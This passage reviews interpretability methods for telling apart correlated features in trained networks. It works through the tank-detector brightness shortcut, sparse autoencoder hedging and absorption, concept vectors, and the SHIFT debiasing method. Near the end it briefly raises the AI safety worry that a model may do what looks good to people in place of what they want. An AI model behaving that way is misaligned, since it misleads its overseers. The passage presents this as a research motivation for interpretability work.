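| ECLAD | yes | yes | yes, with importance near 0 | none of note |
| ACE | no | yes | yes | several concepts of plain background, some with high importance |
| ConceptSHAP | no | yes | no | concepts for B scored as unimportant |

They then repeated the comparison with five types of network and 20 random starts for each. ECLAD located the characters about as accurately as ACE and scored importance better for most combinations of network and dataset.

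ConceptSHAP's result shows the weakness of completeness in a real network. Each image has either an A or a B, so knowing whether an image has a B is enough to predict its label. Posada-Moreno and colleagues point out that a method trained only to preserve the network's accuracy can therefore ignore A, even if the network represents it. With confounded features, such a method may merge the two or drop one and still have perfect completeness.

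None of these datasets poses the tank problem, because Posada-Moreno and colleagues deliberately balanced the irrelevant features between the classes. The scoring also couldn't detect a failure to separate features that share pixels. For example, a red A has only one outline in the answer key, so a method that found "red A" would get full marks for location whether the network used the colour, the shape or both. Darkness would have no outline in the answer key.

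*CENDRe* (2026) reports similar tests on synthetic time series (sequences of measurements) instead of images. The tests include a version of ECLAD adapted to time series. Both columns show averages over nine datasets, and higher is better.

| Method | Locating concepts | Scoring importance |
|---|---|---|
| ECLAD for time series | 0.741 | 0.556 |
| CENDRe with k-means | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| CENDRe with silhouette | about 0.65 | 0.792 |
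| CENDRe with HDBSCAN | about 0.63 | 0.858 |

In this table, the methods that were better at locating concepts were worse at scoring their importance. The three versions of CENDRe differ only in how they choose clusters, so even a small change in a method can improve one result and harm the other. ECLAD scored importance poorly here but did well on images, though the data are too different for one result to refute the other.

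There doesn't seem to be an image benchmark yet that compares discovery methods on planted shortcuts, including shortcuts that overlap the object. Sauter and colleagues planted shortcuts in microscope images but tested only ACE.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders were developed mainly to interpret language models, and researchers now apply them to image models too. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's activations from a long list of numbers called latents, most of which are zero for any one input. For an activation a, it computes

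f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

where f is the list of latents, â is the reconstruction, and σ typically sets negative values to zero. Each latent has its own direction in W_dec, and this direction serves as the concept. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λS(f)

S(f) is often the sum of the latents, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest latents.

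When features always occur together, a sparse autoencoder's penalty favours combining them into one latent. Suppose that brightness and tank shape are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that every tank photograph contains both at strength 1. Two separate latents would each have the value 1, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them would have the value √2, or about 1.41, and would reconstruct the activation equally well. Splitting the features therefore increases the sparse autoencoder's penalty, whereas in matrix factorisation it simply brings no benefit.

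A few mismatched photographs don't necessarily change this. Suppose 49 of 100 photographs show a bright tank, 49 show a dark forest, one shows a dark tank and one shows a bright forest. With separate latents for brightness and tank shape, the sparsity penalty would average 1.00 per photograph. With one merged latent for bright tanks and an extra latent for each of the two exceptions, it would average only 0.71, again with perfect reconstruction. Training would therefore favor learning "bright tank" as a concept of its own if the autoencoder had latents to spare.

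Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the opposite situation, in which the autoencoder has too few latents. They simulated activations from two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, and trained an autoencoder with a single latent. Ideally, the latent would represent f₁ and ignore f₂.

| Relation between the features | Chance of f₂ with f₁ | Chance of f₂ without f₁ | What the latent learned |
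|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | f₁ alone |
| f₂ occurs only with f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | f₁ and about a quarter as much f₂ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | f₁ and some f₂, unless the penalty was high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | f₁ minus some f₂ |

Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "feature hedging". It happens because the squared error is lower when one latent reconstructs both features imperfectly than when it reconstructs one perfectly and misses the other. In the tank photographs, darkness and tanks are negatively correlated, so a latent for tanks would tend to include negative darkness, or brightness.

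When the autoencoder had two latents, it learned both features correctly in the positively and negatively correlated cases. This shows that correlation alone doesn't prevent separation. But these correlations were mild, and each feature often occurred without the other, which never happens in the original tank photographs.

In real networks, the number of features is unknown and probably larger than the number of latents. Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old latents shifted along the directions of the new ones. A shift greater than chance suggests that the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents. Hedging fell sharply as they increased the number of latents from 128 to 65,536, but it never reached zero.

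Adding latents also worsens feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a language model's latent for American cities may not activate on New York and Detroit because those cities have their own latents. Similarly, a brightness latent could fail to activate on bright tanks if "bright tank" had its own latent. An engineer who checked the brightness latent on tank photographs would then wrongly rule out brightness. Matryoshka autoencoders, which also train smaller sets of latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, reduce absorption but increase hedging.

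It is also unclear how often an autoencoder's concepts are the only ones that fit the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this a stubborn issue, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as poorly understood. The classical guarantees require the directions of different concepts to be close to perpendicular. In the tank example, the directions are exactly perpendicular, but the problem arises because the amounts always change together.

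### Autoencoders for images

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports the most encouraging result for darkness. It examined concepts in DINO, an image model that learns without labels. DINO divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. It also has a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. Some concepts appeared only in particular tokens, such as the registers, and captured properties of the whole scene, including illumination and motion blur.

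An automatic method can therefore find a concept for lighting, which ACE could hardly do because it works with pieces of photographs. However, the concepts came from a general model, and such models learn from large collections in which bright and dark scenes contain many kinds of objects. An autoencoder trained only on the 100 tank photographs would lack that variety. An engineer would do better to run the Army's detector on a broad collection of images and train the autoencoder on those activations. If the detector still represents brightness and tanks separately, the autoencoder might then learn a separate latent for each.

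The same study found that DINO's concepts for classification include "Elsewhere" detectors, which respond to the area outside an object. A concept that highlights the forest around a tank may therefore depend on where the tank is, so it doesn't by itself show that the tank detector uses the background as a shortcut.

A separate latent for brightness would still not prove that the detector relies on brightness. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* looks for concepts that a classifier links to a class even though the two rarely occur together in unbiased images. For the tank detector, this would require a set of images in which tanks are no more common in bright pictures than in dark ones. A more direct test is to suppress the latent and see whether the detector's output changes.

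*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested both suppressing latents and blurring pixels in a network that recognises types of aircraft. Blurring the regions where selected latents were active weakened the network's evidence for its answer more than blurring random regions did. Suppressing the latents had a much smaller effect and never changed the final answer. One explanation is that the network spreads its evidence over many latents, so enough remains when one is removed. Another is that the blurred regions contained other properties that the network used. If a brightness latent behaved the same way, suppressing it might leave the tank detector's answers unchanged even though the detector relied only on brightness.

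## What extra information does it take to tell two correlated features apart?

The tanks were all photographed on bright days and the scenes without tanks on dark days, so the labels can't show which property the Pentagon meant the detector to learn. Another thousand photographs of the same two kinds wouldn't help. Someone has to supply information that these photographs don't contain, for example by labelling one photograph of a tank on a dark day.

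It is easier to find out which property the trained detector relies on. Testing the detector on edited photographs, such as darkened pictures of tanks, works even if the properties were perfectly correlated in training, and it requires no new labels. ACE uses only existing photographs and the detector's responses to pieces of them, and two theoretical papers help explain how little can be learned from these.

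### When can an algorithm separate features by itself?

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, study whether a method can recover the independent factors that generate images, such as brightness and tank shape, from the images alone. They prove that two or more such factors can always be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every mixture depends on every factor, yet the mixtures have the same joint probability distribution as the factors. The images therefore provide no evidence for the factors over the mixtures.

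Bell curves make this easy to see. Suppose brightness b and tank shape t are independent and both follow the standard bell curve. Then

u = (b + t)/√2 and w = (b − t)/√2

are also independent, and they follow the same curve. A high u means "bright with a clear tank", and a high w means "bright with little sign of a tank". A method could return u and w in place of b and t, and no further images of the same kind would reveal the mistake.

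The proof covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for correlated ones. They add that the task may be possible in practice if real images have structure that a method can exploit. Someone still has to decide which structure to assume. When they trained more than 12,000 models with six such methods on seven datasets, the random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the method. They found no way to recognise the good models without labels for the true factors.

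Those methods train a new network to represent images. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) study the corresponding question for finding concepts in an existing network. In their opening example, a standard pretrained classifier labelled a traffic light at night "jack-o'-lantern". Most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds, and one neuron near the output responded to very dark images. That neuron added about 0.46 to the "jack-o'-lantern" score and 0.29 to the "traffic light" score (its activation multiplied by its weights).

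The original explanation described this neuron as "candles, burning, flame, fire", and Leemann and colleagues renamed it "darkness" for their paper. An engineer who read only the original description might have concluded that the classifier mistook the light for a flame. Leemann and colleagues could have tested the two interpretations by brightening the photograph, but they don't report doing so.

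They call a method identifiable if it provably recovers the true components behind the images. Suppose the activation is e = Dz, where z lists the true components and D is an unknown matrix that mixes them without losing any. A method returns a matrix M of concept directions, and it succeeds if

Me = PSz

where P only reorders the components and S only rescales them. Brightness may come second on the list and in different units, but it must not contain any tank shape. Leemann and colleagues prove that four methods succeed under the following conditions.

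| Method | Condition on the components | Condition on the images or network |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uncorrelated, with different variances | The network represents them in perpendicular directions |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, and at most one follows a bell curve | The network can represent them in any directions |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | Any correlation | Each component changes different pixels |
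| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | Any correlation | The components' effects on the pixels are perpendicular, and their relative sizes vary |

PCA and ICA can't separate darkness from tanks when the two are correlated, because PCA looks for uncorrelated components and ICA looks for independent ones. Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) and independent mechanism analysis (IMA) get the extra information from how each component changes the pixels. DMA, for instance, looks for concepts whose heat maps don't overlap.

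In a picture of four pixels with a tank in the first two, a small increase in brightness changes the pixels by (1, 1, 1, 1). If the tank's hull is lighter than the background and its tracks are darker by the same amount, making the tank more visible changes the pixels by (1, −1, 0, 0). Both changes affect the first two pixels, so DMA's condition fails. But their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so they are perpendicular, as IMA requires. If the whole tank is darker than the trees behind it, making it more visible changes the pixels by (−1, −1, 0, 0), the dot product is −2, and neither condition holds. IMA's guarantee therefore depends on whether making the tank more visible changes the picture's average brightness.

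DMA and IMA also require a network that represents all the components and responds to nothing else. A detector that has learned only brightness may not represent tank shape at all, in which case no choice of directions can recover it.

Leemann and colleagues tested the methods on drawings whose properties they controlled. In one set, a single bar varied in colour, width and position, and IMA recovered these components even though they shared pixels. However, the researchers had constructed the encoder mathematically to meet the conditions.

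A more realistic test used a classifier trained on pictures of geometric objects in which two of the colours were correlated. The scores below reach 1 if each discovered concept predicts exactly one true component.

| Method | No correlation | Strong correlation | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own neurons | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.238 |
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.238 |
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.409 |
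| IMA | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.295 |
| DMA | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.435 |

DMA was the best method under correlation, but its scores were far from 1. ICA and DMA scored higher at the strongest correlation than at the next strongest. Leemann and colleagues explain that the methods then treat the two colours as a single component, which makes the rest of the problem easier. For the tank detector, a method would then score better by merging the two features that the engineer wants to separate.

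In another experiment, with a network trained to reconstruct images, DMA and IMA lost their advantage once the correlation between two colours exceeded 0.85, possibly because the network had merged the colours. On photographs of a robot arm, one of the two methods performed best in only 7 of 12 comparisons, compared with 11 of 12 on the geometric objects. Assumptions about pixels can help with moderate correlations, but are a weak substitute for images in which the features appear separately.

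### Counterexamples that differ in one feature

ACE's score for the tank hull was wrong because the counterexamples were darker than the hull. The obvious remedy is to compare images that differ only in the feature of interest. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains that a CAV for a shortcut should usually come from images of a single class. If the images come from both classes, the CAV points towards a mixture of the shortcut and the feature that defines the class.

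The size of this mixture is easy to calculate. Suppose brightness adds a vector d₁ to the activation and a tank adds d₂. The photographs consist of 49 bright tanks, one dark tank, one bright forest and 49 dark forests, so 98% of the bright pictures contain a tank and 2% of the dark ones do. The difference between the bright average and the dark average is then

d₁ + (0.98 − 0.02) d₂ = d₁ + 0.96 d₂

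A CAV labelled "brightness" would point nearly as much in the tank direction as in the brightness direction. Comparing bright tanks only with dark tanks isolates the brightness direction, d₁, but here that comparison would depend on a single photograph of a dark tank.

The original tank photographs include no dark tanks or bright forests, so they can't be used to compare bright and dark images within one class. But the images used to fit a CAV don't have to come from the training set, and sunny photographs of empty forest are easy to get. In the two-neuron example, dark forest is at (0.2, 0.1), and bright forest would be at (0.8, 0.1). The hull is at (0.8, 0.9), and the brightness detector's gradient is (2, 0).

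| Comparison | What differs | CAV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull and dark forest | Brightness and tank | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 |
| Bright forest and dark forest | Brightness | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Hull and bright forest | Tank | (0, 1) | 0 |

The matched comparisons give the right answers without any dark photographs of tanks. They can't show whether brightness affects the detector differently when a tank is present, because both pictures in the brightness comparison show empty forest.

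Matching also controls only for the properties the engineer thought to match. Sunny forests may have sharper shadows and bluer skies than gloomy ones, so the "brightness" CAV could also capture shadow sharpness and sky color. To avoid this, the engineer could photograph the same trees at different exposures.

### Forcing the directions apart

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, add a geometric assumption instead of new images. They fit the CAVs for many labelled concepts at once and penalise any overlap between them. The quantity to minimise is

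L = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

where L_CAV measures how poorly the CAVs fit their own concepts. Each row of C is one CAV, so CCᵀ is a table of the cosine similarities between them. The identity matrix I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the double bars with the exponent mean adding up the squared entries. For two CAVs with a similarity of 0.6, as the hull and the leaves had earlier, the penalty is 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. It is zero if they are perpendicular. The number α sets the weight of the penalty, and a variant of the formula gives extra weight to chosen pairs of concepts.

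They tested this on CelebA, which labels 40 attributes of each face, and on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds. In FunnyBirds, they made each type of beak appear with a particular type of tail 70% of the time. On both datasets, the CAVs became almost perpendicular within 300 rounds of training and, on average, still separated images with and without their concepts nearly as well as before. How well they did this changed more for individual concepts. In one network trained on CelebA, the CAV for "pale skin" improved the most and the one for "young" worsened the most.

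A CAV for "necktie" could separate images well partly by detecting men, so good separation is limited evidence that the CAV points in the right direction. A better test is to edit images with the CAV and see what changes. When Erogullari and colleagues moved an image generator's activations along the ordinary necktie CAV, the faces gained moustaches and glasses as well as neckties. Moving the activations along the perpendicular CAV added a necktie and changed the rest of the image much less.

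The researchers also used the CAVs to remove a shortcut. They stamped a date on 40% of the blond people and 0.5% of the others, and added a white box to half of the stamped images and 10% of the rest. They trained a network on these images and corrected it with P-ClArC, a method that replaces each activation a with

a + [v · (z − a)] v

where v is the CAV for the stamp and z is the average activation of images without it. All images then have the same value along v, so the later layers can't use it. With the ordinary CAV, the network coped slightly better with added stamps, but its accuracy on clean images dropped sharply. With the perpendicular CAV, it did well on both.

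The ordinary CAV can do such damage in the tank example. Suppose the engineer tries to remove brightness with the CAV (0.6, 0.8), which came from comparing bright tanks with dark forest. If z is the dark forest's activation, (0.2, 0.1), the formula moves the bright tank's activation from (0.8, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.1) as well, so the detector can no longer tell tanks from empty forest.

But perpendicular CAVs aren't necessarily correct. Leemann and colleagues think real networks are unlikely to represent the true components in perpendicular directions. Suppose a network represents brightness as (1, 0) and tank shape as (0.6, 0.8), and the detector's gradient is (0.8, −0.6). Its sensitivity to tank shape is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so tank shape doesn't affect its output. Rotating both directions by equal amounts until they are perpendicular moves the tank direction to about (0.32, 0.95). The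 sensitivity becomes −0.32, and the TCAV score for tanks would be 0, which would wrongly suggest that tank shape counts against the answer "tank".

The penalty can't help tell brightness from tanks on the original 100 photographs, because the labels for "bright" and "tank" are identical and swapping the two CAVs leaves L unchanged. The procedure could return two perpendicular directions, but nothing would show which was brightness. In the experiments with necktie and date stamp, by contrast, many images contained one of the correlated features without the other.

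### What labels and a teacher add

Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a network that has learned a shortcut. One of their datasets, Squares, closely resembles the tank problem. Each image shows a small square on a plain background, and the network has to tell whether the square is dark or bright. The brightness of the background predicts the answer in 98% of the 800 training images, which leaves only eight images in each of the two mismatched groups.

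The uncorrected network scored 97.5% on validation images with the same correlation. It scored 51.1% on test images with equal numbers from all four groups, and only 1.8% on its worst group.

Four of the correction methods need to know which group each image belongs to, such as "dark square on a bright background":

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
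- Group DRO retrains the whole network with extra weight on the groups it gets most wrong.
- P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from the activations, as described above.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on the square of its sensitivity to the shortcut's CAV.

The other method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses a generative model to edit each image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups, on the dataset versions in which the shortcut predicted both classes equally well.

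| Method | Squares | Cancer in tissue (hospital's colour cast) | Blond hair (gender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 51.1% | 55.3% | 72.7% |
| DFR | 52.1% | 63.2% | 73.1% |
| Group DRO | 61.3% | 72.6% | 73.0% |
| P-ClArC | 78.6% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.6% | 81.3% | 74.5% |
| CFKD | 94.5% | 78.7% | 79.1% |

CFKD had the best average accuracy on six of the study's nine datasets. But its teacher was a network that the researchers had trained on balanced data, so CFKD used information that the other methods didn't have. Bender also helped invent CFKD. The method didn't help on a different version of the tissue data, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

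For P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, the researchers tried both CAVs from a support vector machine and pattern-based CAVs, which Pahde and colleagues recommend. The formula for a pattern-based CAV is

v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

where a is the activation and q is 1 for images with the shortcut and 0 for the rest. With labels of this yes-or-no kind, v equals the difference between the two averages. Pattern-based CAVs usually worked better with P-ClArC. On photographs of ovarian follicles, however, the validation images favoured a support vector machine that led to a test accuracy of 76.6%, while the pattern-based CAV would have reached 81.1% with the same settings.

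The best layer depended on the shortcut. For Squares, P-ClArC worked best immediately after the first convolutional layer. ACE usually uses a late layer, which may therefore be a poor place to look for brightness.

Group labels are often the hardest information to get, so Delzer and Bender also tried to produce them with SpRAy, which groups images by the similarity of their heat maps. This worked almost perfectly for background brightness. For a watermark on smiling faces, only 20% of the labels in one mismatched group were right, and for gender they got no usable labels. Even when the method worked, a person had to pick out the clusters by eye, because automatic clustering nearly always failed.

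SpRAy couldn't fill the empty cells of the tank table either, because there are no mismatched photographs to find. DFR and Group DRO need images from every group, and the two ClArC methods need at least one class that appears both with and without the shortcut. Of the five methods, only CFKD can start from a perfect correlation, because it generates the missing images. Its generative model would have to produce a convincing dark tank after seeing only bright ones, much as the autoencoder would in Goyal and colleagues' work.

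### Relighting the photograph and painting out the tank

CFKD edits images to retrain a network, but edited images are just as useful for finding out what a network relies on. Squares images are simple enough that Delzer and Bender could draw one for every combination of square and background brightness and plot the network's outputs on a grid. The outputs depended almost entirely on the background, so the plot shows the shortcut directly, without CAVs or clusters.

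An engineer could do the same with the tank detector, starting from each bright photograph of a tank. Darkening it gives a dark tank, painting out the tank gives a bright forest, and doing both gives a dark forest. All four versions show the same scene, so a difference in the detector's output must come from the edits. Averaged over many scenes, the outputs give three quantities:

brightness effect = ½ [(bright tank − dark tank) + (bright forest − dark forest)]

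tank effect = ½ [(bright tank − bright forest) + (dark tank − dark forest)]

interaction = (bright tank − dark tank) − (bright forest − dark forest)

The brightness and tank effects are causal concept effects for a set of scenes in which half are bright and half contain a tank. The interaction measures how much the effect of brightness depends on whether a tank is present. The table applies the formulas to five imaginary detectors, with invented probabilities of answering "tank".

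| The detector answers "tank" if ... | Bright tank | Dark tank | Bright forest | Dark forest | Brightness effect | Tank effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the picture is bright | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| there is a tank | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| brightness and tank add up to enough | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| it is bright and there is a tank | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
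| it is bright or there is a tank | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.90 |

All five give the same outputs for bright tanks and dark forests, so no test on the original photographs could tell them apart. The last three also have the same brightness and tank effects, but the "and" detector would miss every tank on a dark day, while the "or" detector would raise a false alarm at every sunny forest. Only the interaction, or the four averages themselves, would show this difference.

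An interaction in the probabilities doesn't prove that the network combines the features in a special way. Suppose the logit is −2, plus 4 if the picture is bright and 4 if it contains a tank. The two features' effects on the logit just add up, but the probabilities are about 0.998 for a bright tank, 0.88 for a dark tank or a bright forest, and 0.12 for a dark forest, which gives an interaction of −0.64. The probabilities are enough for predicting mistakes, but an engineer who wants to understand the network should also calculate the interaction from the logits.

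The edits themselves can affect the detector's output. For example, painting out a tank may leave a smudge that the detector reacts to. To check, the engineer can paint over an equally large patch of trees in the same scene. If that lowers the output by 0.05 and painting out the tank lowers it by 0.30, the tank itself probably accounts for about 0.25. Darkening a photograph also needs a check, because it leaves sharp shadows in place. A few photographs of tanks taken in real dull weather would show whether the detector gives similar outputs for them and the darkened ones.

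The engineer also has to edit the photograph before any preprocessing. If the system standardises brightness before the picture reaches the network, darkening the original may not change the output, which is the correct result for the system as a whole. Darkening the standardised picture would test the network on an input it never receives in use.

This procedure only tests features that someone has thought of. Counterfactual explanation methods, like the one inside CFKD, automatically search for a small, realistic edit that reverses the network's answer. Delzer and Bender show such an edit for a network that was meant to recognise smiles but had learned to use a watermark. The edited face still isn't smiling, but the watermark is bolder. For the brightness detector, such a method might brighten a dark forest but leave it empty, which would be hard to misread.

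### Judging a network's internal features

Relighting a photograph is easy, but some features can't be edited separately in this way. Sam Marks, an AI researcher, has described the general problem as telling apart classifiers that behave identically on all the available data but reach their answers in different ways. AI safety researchers worry about telling a model that does what people want from one that does what looks good to people. It is hard to see how anyone could edit an input to change only what people want or only what looks good to them.

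SHIFT, a method Marks and colleagues proposed in 2024, relies on a person's judgement of the network's internal features. It uses sparse autoencoders to break the activations into latents and measures which latents most affect the classifier's accuracy. A person inspects those latents and decides which are irrelevant to the task. SHIFT then sets those to zero, and the researchers may retrain the classifier on the original data.

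SHIFT was tested on short biographies of nurses and professors, using training data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* repeats the experiment and compares SHIFT with simpler approaches. All the classifiers in the table were tested on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy in worst group |
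|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased data | 63% | not given |
| All 55 gender latents removed | 88.5% | 76% |
| Only the 10 latents closest to the input removed | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the 45 later latents removed | 84% | 58.5% |
| All 55 removed, then retrained | 93% | not given |
| Trained on unbiased data | 93% | not given |
| Trained on the biased data with gendered words deleted | 93.7% | 89.2% |

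SHIFT, the method from Marks and colleagues, matched a classifier trained on unbiased data without using any unbiased labels. The extra information came from a person who knew that gender was irrelevant to the task. The autoencoders may also have contributed some, because they had learned from general text, in which men are sometimes nurses. Their contribution probably wasn't essential, since anyone could recognise a latent that responds only to "she" and "her".

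The last row gives a reason for doubt, because deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies worked just as well without an autoencoder. That result came from an early layer of the language model. At the later layer that Marks and colleagues had used, deleting the words gave 86.5%. Ten latents close to the input also produced most of SHIFT's effect, so the method may have succeeded here only because it amounted to deleting the same words.

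The critique argues that the test is too easy, but doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. It mentions promising results on more complex datasets, though still in artificial settings. Deleting gendered words requires already suspecting gender, whereas a person using SHIFT could discover the problem by inspecting the most influential latents. The accuracy figures don't show this advantage.

For the tank detector, SHIFT would need separate latents for brightness and tanks, and an autoencoder trained only on the 100 photographs would probably merge them. The engineer could instead give all the photographs the same average brightness and retrain the detector, which is the equivalent of deleting gendered words. That would take an afternoon, but the new detector could still learn to recognise sunny days by their shadows, so the engineer would also have to test it on dark photographs of tanks.
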